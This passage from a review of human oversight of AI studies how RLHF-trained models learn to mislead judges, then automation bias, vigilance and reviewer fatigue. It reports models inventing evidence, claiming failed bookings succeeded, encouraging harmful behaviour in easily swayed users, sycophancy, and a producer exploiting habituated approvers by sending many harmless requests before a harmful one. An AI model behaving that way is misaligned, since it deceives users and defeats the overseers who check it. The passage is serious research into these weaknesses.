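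Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called RLHF a temporary fix because it rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. Field also reports that Christiano warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

### An experiment with human judges

Wen and colleagues used a reading task and a programming task to test whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They saw the passage and the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task,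 ten students judged programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Judges in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments. The other used a general reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model for programming, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest unit tests for each problem, to imitate the simple tests people had written in the pilot study. This substitute predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did (a correlation of 0.59 versus 0.63).

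The judges then assessed answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Judges' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
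| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the answers became hardly any more correct. The false acceptance rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on programs. To make the comparison fair, the researchers calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. If a judge accepted 80% of correct programs both before and after training, the judge's acceptance would have multiplied the odds that a program was correct by 2.7 before training and by 1.7 after.

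The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness does not explain the rise in errors. The error rate rose for most judges (71% to 90%, depending on the setting), not just a few gullible ones. When the researchers rewarded a model for true correctness instead, its answers improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

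The judges' comments and the answers suggest how the training worked. Before training, the reading model often undermined its wrong answers by contradicting itself or citing irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable, including made-up statistics that one judge cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote, which the model had no access to. In one example, both the trained and untrained models' programs were wrong. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the other, but the judge's tests exposed only the better program. The trained model also split its code into fewer functions and used more tangled logic, which made the code harder to read and left judges more dependent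 on their few tests.

### The dispute over what the experiment showed

Wen and colleagues presented these effects as an unintended result of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in a post for the machine learning conference ICLR, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). While trying to build on the experiment, they noticed that their reproduction of the reading model settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. They traced this to the training code, which cut the stories to roughly a tenth of their average length. According to a check by GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

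The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument from the model in training, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In most cases the model in training could not find the right answer and the reward model could not have recognised it, so training could improve little except persuasiveness.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup.

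The corrected run changed several things at once, and a further run helps to separate their effects. It used the new model but kept the old restrictions on the story, and accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. As in the corrected run, however, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text cannot be the only reason it fell in the original setup. The change of model or the added reasoning must have played a part, but the critics did not have enough computing time to find out which.

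The original authors defended both choices as realistic. They said that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who do not have time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither choice, and that the human judges in the earlier research that the setup was modelled on had other help in checking an argument.

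The critique does not change the finding that arguments optimised for a reward model without the passage more often fooled judges who had the passage in front of them. It undermines the claim that standard RLHF would produce such arguments when the model could earn the same reward by being right. The reading results are better evidence about situations where neither the producer nor the judge can find out the truth. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the false acceptance rate would also rise with the corrected training.

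The programming result is less affected but still uncertain. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments or symbols), which may have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not run a corrected version. The result also comes from only ten students, and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

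Both sides agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues call this clearly true in theory and say it has already happened in real products, though they attribute those cases to feedback from users rather than paid raters.

### Feedback from users

A company that trains a model on its users' ratings gets those ratings for free, but users differ from paid raters in ways that affect how their errors can be exploited. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. One language model played the users and rated replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers repeatedly trained another, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to produce the kinds of replies that earned a thumbs-up. (Carroll also worked on the critique of the RLHF experiment.)

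In one scenario, a user asked the assistant to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant reported the error. After training, the assistant often said that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The user here is a judge who cannot see the evidence, and the false report earns approval because the user finds out only later that it is false.

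The researchers also used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the assistant from learning to claim false successes, but the assistant learned instead to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. Mixing in standard safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up 75% of the mix. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was.

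In another scenario, users described a personal problem, such as the temptation to take drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Only 2% of them gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour, and these users' descriptions of themselves hinted that they were easily swayed. The chatbot learned to encourage these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all judges would barely show such a change, because even if a model fooled 2% of its judges every time, the overall false acceptance rate would rise by at most two percentage points.

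Paid raters are harder to target in this way because the model normally has no information about who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only the errors that raters share. Williams and colleagues note an exception for raters who talk with the model, since they reveal something about themselves in the conversation. The study's main weakness is that it involved no real people. The researchers concede that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic for most users, but argue that a small minority who behave this way would be enough for a model to learn to target them.

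Real users' ratings helped make GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic after an update in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

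OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to existing signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

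The episode is weaker evidence about cause than an experiment would be, because the update changed several things at once and OpenAI did not publish separate measurements of their effects. It also concerns how much people liked the answers, not whether they accepted wrong ones. But it shows how checks before a release can have the same weakness as the training. OpenAI had tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. They judged it by much the same standard as the users whose ratings had helped to train it, so their approval was poor evidence that the training had gone well. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users' response was positive.

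## Automation bias: judges who defer to a machine's advice

Many judges now see a machine's advice, such as an AI tool's list of suspected bugs for a code reviewer or a program's marks on a scan for a radiologist. Automation bias is the tendency to follow such advice instead of checking for oneself, including when the advice is wrong. It doesn't depend on a persuasive argument, since a mark on a scan comes without reasons.

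### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Kathleen Mosier and colleagues named automation bias in the 1990s, in research on pilots in highly automated cockpits. They divided it into commission errors and omission errors (recounted in Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*). A person makes a commission error when they give up a correct judgement for the machine's wrong one, and an omission error when they miss a problem that the machine failed to flag.

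Suppose a reviewer runs an AI tool on a 300-line program that has a bug in its date function. If she suspects the bug but approves the program because the tool reports no problem there, she makes a commission error. If the tool lists three bugs elsewhere, and she checks those and approves the rest unread, she makes an omission error. Both errors make her accept a wrong program, which raises her false acceptance rate, f. A false alarm from the tool can instead make her reject a correct program, which lowers her true acceptance rate, t.

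Lisanne Bainbridge raised a related worry about process control in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automating a plant leaves its operators to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. Shi and colleagues trace two later strands of this research. In one, Mosier, Linda Skitka and others documented operators who deferred to a machine even when their own judgement was correct. In the other, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) described complacency, in which busy people monitor a machine less well the more they trust it.

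People can also rely on a machine too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls this disuse and notes that false alarms often cause it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people follow wrong advice because they either overlook signs of error or believe the machine's judgement is better than their own. That belief is sometimes correct, so deferring to the machine is not always a mistake.

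### More help, fewer corrections

Shi and colleagues tested whether AI help makes people better at overseeing AI. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Three people judged each item without help, and three more judged it with each of two kinds of help. Some items asked whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Other items tested factual knowledge or reasoning. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and models often err, and counted the most common of the three raters' answers as the human verdict.

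For one kind of help, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence in each to discourage deference. For the other kind, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

Overall accuracy barely moved. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But these averages mix items that the model got right when it answered alone with items that it got wrong. The researchers therefore define two conditional accuracies:

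q₁ = the share of items that people get right among those the model gets right,

q₀ = the share of items that people get right among those the model gets wrong.

Overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how often the model is right and wrong. The table's values of q₁ follow from the study's other figures.

| Help | Model compared | q₁ | q₀ | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
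| None | Sonnet | 76.3% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Sonnet's candidate answers | Sonnet | 83.6% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| None | Gemini | 77.6% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Gemini's smaller questions | Gemini | 89.1% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the items. On 15.5% of all items it was right and the unaided raters were wrong, so both were right on 49.8%, and q₁ is 49.8/65.3, or 76.3%. Unaided accuracy is then

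0.653 × 0.763 + 0.347 × 0.367 = 0.498 + 0.127 = 0.625.

With Sonnet's candidates, q₁ was 7.3 points higher and q₀ was 16.1 points lower, which gives

0.653 × 0.836 + 0.347 × 0.206 = 0.546 + 0.071 = 0.617.

The raters with help got about 190 more items right than the raters without help where Sonnet was right, and about 220 fewer where Sonnet was wrong. The two changes nearly cancel in the average, but the losses matter more, because anyone who already has Sonnet's answers needs people mainly for the items Sonnet gets wrong. The raters with help corrected little more than half as many of those as the raters without help.

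The loss also shows up in t and f. If every item had only two possible answers and people were judging whether to accept Sonnet's, t would be q₁ and f would be 1 − q₀. A human verdict in Sonnet's favour would then multiply the odds that Sonnet was right by 1.21 without help and by only 1.05 with it. These figures are approximate because some items had more than two answers, but the second is close to 1, and a factor of 1 would mean that people's agreement with Sonnet gave no information about whether it was right.

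Accuracy on detailed plans for a household robot changed in the same way. On unsafe plans, it was 89.7% without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's questions. On safe plans, it was higher with help. Raters with help seem to have been more willing to approve a plan, whether or not it was safe.

### Was it deference?

The study does not establish that the help caused the losses. Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies on the recruitment site Prolific, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. They also tested each kind of help with only one model, so the study cannot separate the effect of the kind of help from the effect of the model.

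Also, q₁ and q₀ depend on the answers each model gave alone, not on the advice raters saw. On two of the eight datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping raters, so some of the loss there may come from worse advice rather than greater deference. On one of these, a set of factual questions, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's candidates than without help.

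The raters' choices among the candidates are more direct evidence. Sometimes the candidate that Sonnet ranked highest was wrong but another on the list was right. Among raters who chose from the list in these cases, only 11% picked the right candidate in the deception dataset, and only 16% did in a dataset about which of two replies a user had preferred. The list had at most three candidates, so picking at random would have been right at least a third of the time. The raters could not see the ranking, so they were not simply copying the top answer. Perhaps Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer were more convincing, or the features that misled Sonnet also misled people.

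In one conversation from the deception dataset, a user asked which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group. The assistant chose "statistically less likely", which presumes that the user is male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant replied that it had no information. All three unaided raters called this deceptive, matching the gold label. Sonnet's candidate answers included "deceptive" with the right reason, but two of the three raters who saw them chose "not deceptive". Shi and colleagues picked this case because the difference was large, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

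Gemini's method was meant to leave the uncertain parts of a task to people, but it often left them very little. On a dataset of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so most raters were reviewing a finished set of answers. Spending longer on a task does not help much if raters spend the time following the model's reasoning. In one case, every smaller question favoured the same wrong reply, and all three raters chose it after 57 to 347 seconds. The unaided raters took 27 to 80 seconds, and all of them chose the right reply.

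### Human errors still differ from a model's

The same study also gives a good reason to keep people involved. Unaided people's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with each other. Someone who always knew whether to trust the person or the model would be right on 78% to 79% of the test items, compared with 75% for someone who always knew which of the two models to trust. Unaided people were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

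In one group of household robot tasks, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe tasks that people accepted. Sonnet was better at recognising safe tasks. It accepted 15 that people refused, while people accepted one that Sonnet refused.

With help, much of this difference disappeared. The accuracies in the table imply that the correlation between the raters' errors and Sonnet's was about 0.39 without help and 0.62 with Sonnet's candidates. For Gemini, it was about 0.41 without help and 0.68 with help. These estimates cover all the items, while the published correlations cover only the test items, but the gap between the correlations with and without help is large. Raters who had seen a model's advice were about as poor a source of independent information as a second model.

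Even unaided human verdicts are hard to use well, because nobody knows in advance which items the model will get wrong. The researchers tested automatic rules for choosing between the human answer and the model's across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than that of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

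### Trials with clinicians

Randomised trials in medicine give clearer evidence about cause and effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

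Physicians who received recommendations containing errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. So neither training nor the freedom to ignore the advice was enough to protect them. However, the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

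Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured the harm by comparing clinicians' decisions with and without an AI model's predictions. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to decide how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, whose descriptions were based on real cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these, and each condition called for a different treatment. The clinicians treated three patients alone and then six with the model's predictions. A random half of them saw every prediction. The others saw, in place of each wrong prediction, a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

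The table shows their decisions about the conditions that the model got wrong. (The model also withheld a few correct predictions, to imitate an imperfect filter.)

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Unnecessary treatment, share of patients without the condition | Missed treatment, share of patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
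| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions led to more errors of both kinds. Withholding them brought unnecessary treatment back to normal but did not reduce missed treatment. This resembles an omission error, because clinicians seem to have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Alternatively, the predictions still on display may have drawn their attention to other conditions. Clinicians always judged the unaided cases first, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the comparison with no AI.

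The form of the advice also affects how often judges repeat its errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, alone or with output from GPT-4. The errors in that output were the model's own, not planted by the researchers. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis gave the same wrong answer 25% to 31% of the time, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so 30% of the time. Among those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, 63% to 80% of answers matched the wrong one at the top. As with Sonnet's candidates, listing alternatives did not encourage independent thought.

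These percentages don't measure only deference, because some of those radiologists would have made the same mistake alone and the model's errors fell on different cases in each format. Step-by-step reasoning also raised overall accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. Part of that gain may come from better diagnoses by the model. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage on the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

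### Experience, and how often the machine is wrong

Experienced clinicians usually resist wrong advice better than inexperienced ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated only 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, down from 79.7% when it was right. Very experienced readers did better, but their share of correct ratings still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

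*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans on which an AI had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the marks, but only 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both cases. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, which is too few to conclude that experts are immune, especially given the mammogram results.

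A trial of AI-assisted lung pathology seems much more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI help. They switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). Diagnoses improved with AI help more often than they worsened.

But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, and in at least 81 of the 120 the pathologist was also wrong without help. That leaves at most 39 observations in which wrong advice could have overturned a correct diagnosis, and it did so in 12, or at least 31%. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between two readings of the same case, but the low overall rate still seems to be due more to the AI's accuracy than to the pathologists' resistance to wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026),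 another pathology experiment, found that wrong AI guidance overturned correct assessments at a rate of 7%, although AI help generally improved performance.

Trials with many planted errors can show what people do when advice is wrong, but they can't show whether the advice does more harm than good in ordinary use, because that depends on how often it is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. At those rates, the feedback raises average accuracy if it is right more than 26% of the time, since 4.8/(13.4 + 4.8) = 0.26. For students, who gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, the threshold is 42%. These calculations assume that people's reactions to correct and incorrect feedback don't depend on how often the feedback is wrong.

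### When deference is reasonable

A judge who always follows an adviser is exactly as accurate as the adviser. If the adviser is more accurate than she is, and she can't tell when it is wrong, following it is the best she can do. The raters in the study by Shi and colleagues would have scored 65.3% by copying Sonnet's answers, more than they scored alone or with its help.

Some doctors seem to defer too little. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors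 with AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that this is the usual pattern where AI is consistently better than people.

The right amount of deference also depends on the individual judge. Roy and colleagues cite a study of computer-aided mammography by Povyakalo and others, in which the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue detected 1.6 percentage points more of the cancers with the computer's prompts, while the six best readers detected 14.5 points fewer. An average over all the readers would have hidden the decline among the best.

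A judge who copies an adviser takes on its t and f and any exploitable errors, so a producer that learns to fool the adviser also learns to fool her. Copying may still improve her verdicts if the adviser is accurate and its errors are unrelated to the producer's. If the adviser is the same model that wrote the answer, it will tend to approve its own mistakes, and a judge who defers to it will approve them too.

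## Fatigue, time limits and the difficulty of spotting rare errors

Judges also miss errors that nobody has argued for and no machine has endorsed. This can have at least four causes, although people often attribute it to fatigue alone. Attention declines over a long session, rare errors are easier to miss, hurried judges notice less, and someone who approves hundreds of requests may stop reading them. These causes need different remedies. A rest break, for example, can restore attention, but it gives a judge no reason to expect more errors.

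### Attention over a long watch

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth devised a test for the British air force, which needed people to watch radar screens. Participants watched a pointer step around a clock-like dial and reported its occasional double steps. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, the test lasted more than two hours, and even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that performance was reliably worse after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

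Psychologists still disagree about what declines. People might become worse at telling signals from non-signals (lower sensitivity, d′), or they might demand stronger evidence before reporting a signal (a shifted threshold). Two teams reached opposite conclusions in 1963. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a sizeable average loss of sensitivity, but Thomson and colleagues later argued that such losses can be an artefact. Observers in these tasks raise so few false alarms that their false-alarm rate can hardly fall. If they become more cautious, only their detections drop, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

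Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen, but they do not accept that sensitivity never falls. Observers may also stop looking for a while. A reanalysis of one large data set no longer found evidence of lower sensitivity once it allowed for such lapses.

The signals in Mackworth's experiments lasted only a moment, whereas a program or a proof stays in front of the reviewer until she moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for medical scans. The vigilance experiments therefore apply most directly to people who monitor something live, such as the actions of an AI agent.

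### When errors are rare

In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's classic experiment on rare targets, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did (recounted in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). For someone checking answers, the target is an error, so a miss is a false acceptance and the miss rate is f.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a later experiment in which the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 10%. People found 40% of the rare targets, compared with 58% of the common ones, but their false alarms also fell, from 2% to 0.4% of the images without a target. Calculating sensitivity from these averages gives a d′ of about 2.3 with common targets and 2.4 with rare ones. People could distinguish images with a target from those without about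 as well as before, but they had become less willing to report a target.

A judge who expects nearly every answer to be correct wants stronger evidence of an error before rejecting an answer. This raises both her false acceptance rate, f, and her true acceptance rate, t.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. The threshold moved by 1.8 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while sensitivity did not change significantly. The shift was not significantly smaller for radiologists and security officers than for novices. The true average is probably below 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons were left out because they lacked the necessary data.

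The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. With rare targets, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks shift the other way and start counting milder cases as targets. Many reviewers rarely learn what they missed, so laboratory experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate how much reviewers shift. These experiments also used images, and the results may differ for people reading code or a proof.

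### When the producer improves

Suppose a judge checks 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and misses 10% of the wrong ones (an assumed rate). The producer then improves until only 10 in 1,000 are wrong, and the judge's miss rate rises to 30%, as in the classic experiment. If her ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones stays the same (d′ = 2.5), the share of correct answers she accepts must rise from 89% to 98%.

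| Per 1,000 answers | 20% wrong | 1% wrong, threshold unchanged | 1% wrong, threshold shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Miss rate (f) | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong answers caught | 180 | 9 | 7 |
| Correct answers rejected | 89 | 110 | 24 |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The producer made 20 times fewer errors, but the number getting through fell only from 20 to 3, a factor of less than 7. If the improved producer also delivers seven times as many answers, 21 errors get through, slightly more than at the start.

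The shift lets two more errors through but spares about 86 correct answers from rejection, so it is worthwhile unless a missed error does more than about 43 times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed typing error in a report may not do that much harm, but a missed security hole in a bank's software easily could. The judge probably does not make this calculation, and she may set her threshold by how often errors occur when she should set it by how much harm they do.

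Checking also becomes less rewarding. At five minutes per answer, the judge used to catch an error about every 28 minutes and now catches one about every 12 hours.

### Not knowing where to look

In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, calls the time and effort needed to check AI output the verification burden. In her account, people writing a report usually know when it is good enough, but it is much less clear to people checking one when to stop, because they do not know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it might take.

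A judge who misses 30% of errors will find nothing wrong with many incorrect answers, so finding no error does not prove that an answer is correct. But looking further becomes harder to justify as the producer improves. In the example above, 2.7% of the answers the judge accepted from the original producer were wrong, compared with only 1% of the improved producer's answers before anyone has read them.

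Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) note in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* that people also answer "absent" faster when targets are rare. In a leading account of visual search, people therefore have two thresholds, one for how much evidence counts as a target and one for how long to search before giving up. A reviewer who knows what a bug looks like can still miss one on line 280 because she stopped reading at line 150.

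Good and bad passages of AI output sound equally confident, so reviewers have few clues about where to look for errors. Feigh cites a study in which a model's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones, where they needed help most. Finding an error also creates work, because someone has to correct it and then check the correction. People are less likely to make corrections that take more work.

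### Less time per answer

Time pressure should affect a judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, as well as her threshold for accepting them. In the simplest model, she gathers independent pieces of evidence at a steady rate, so her sensitivity (d′) grows with the square root of the time she spends. A judge with d′ = 2.5 and no bias toward accepting or rejecting accepts 89% of correct answers and 11% of wrong ones. With a quarter of the time, her d′ halves to 1.25, and she accepts 73% of correct answers and 27% of wrong ones. The rarity effect, by contrast, raises both acceptance rates.

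Real judges may not follow this model. Caruso and colleagues expected tight time limits to reduce sensitivity and enlarge the shift in threshold, but found no significant difference between studies with limits under six seconds and studies with no limit. They suspect that experimenters who set short deadlines tend to use simpler images, so the result does not show that hurrying is harmless.

### Approving by habit

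A person who has to approve each command before an AI agent runs it may see almost the same request hundreds of times a day. The response to a repeated stimulus fades, which is called habituation. A fully habituated judge clicks "approve" without looking. This differs from the rarity effect, in which the judge looks at the answer and decides that nothing is wrong.

The two can be hard to separate. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes some misses of rare targets to a motor habit in which people get so used to pressing the "absent" key that they press it before they finish searching. Caruso and colleagues cite earlier work in which forcing people to wait before answering reduced the shift towards "absent". The delay may interrupt the habit, but it also gives people more time to look.

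Such habits can grow out of reasonable experience. Feigh points out that checking feels unproductive when automation usually works, so people may gradually become less vigilant. A producer could exploit this by sending many harmless requests before a harmful one. Each approval would make the next request look more routine, even though the judge would be just as able to detect a problem if she read it.

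### Parole rulings and meal breaks

The best-known evidence that fatigue affects expert decisions comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions had tired the judges, who then took the easier option of leaving a prisoner where he was. Almost half of the rulings they counted as rejections were postponements.

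The pattern is evidence of fatigue only if early and late cases are alike. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In their data, prisoners without a lawyer succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. This ordering could explain part of the decline, but even if every prisoner with a lawyer went first, the success rate would fall only from 35% to 15%. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained when they controlled for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

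*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) offered another explanation for the decline. Favourable rulings took longer, 7.4 minutes on average against 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and a judge who wants to finish on time may avoid starting a case that looks long just before a break. In Glöckner's simulation, 12% of favourable cases would still fit into the last five minutes, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all cases were favourable, only about 13% of those that fit would be favourable. The postponed case then opens the next session and raises the success rate at its start. The share of favourable rulings could therefore fall steeply before a break even if the judge applied the same standard throughout.

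This explanation requires judges to guess roughly how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues maintain that the judges knew nothing about the case in advance. Without foresight, the simulated decline appeared only when Glöckner copied the original study's practice of dropping the last 5% of cases and made successive rulings slightly similar. *Impossibly hungry judges*, an essay in Nautilus, dismisses the finding outright on the grounds that no psychological mechanism could cause so large an effect.

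*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) still finds a decline, though a smaller one, in newly collected data from the same parole system. In 804 rulings, the success rate fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session. With controls for lawyers and other features of the case, each later place in the queue lowered a prisoner's chance of success by 1.4 percentage points, or about 12 points over nine places. The researchers tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that planning was the main cause.

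Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, so the replication is not fully independent. It also does not show whether the cause is fatigue, hunger, mood or something else. Neither study measures accuracy, because there is no gold label for who deserved parole. If tired people do fall back on the easiest option, which option that is depends on the task. A parole judge may refuse, but a code reviewer who can clear her queue with one click may approve.

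### Does deciding use up a resource?

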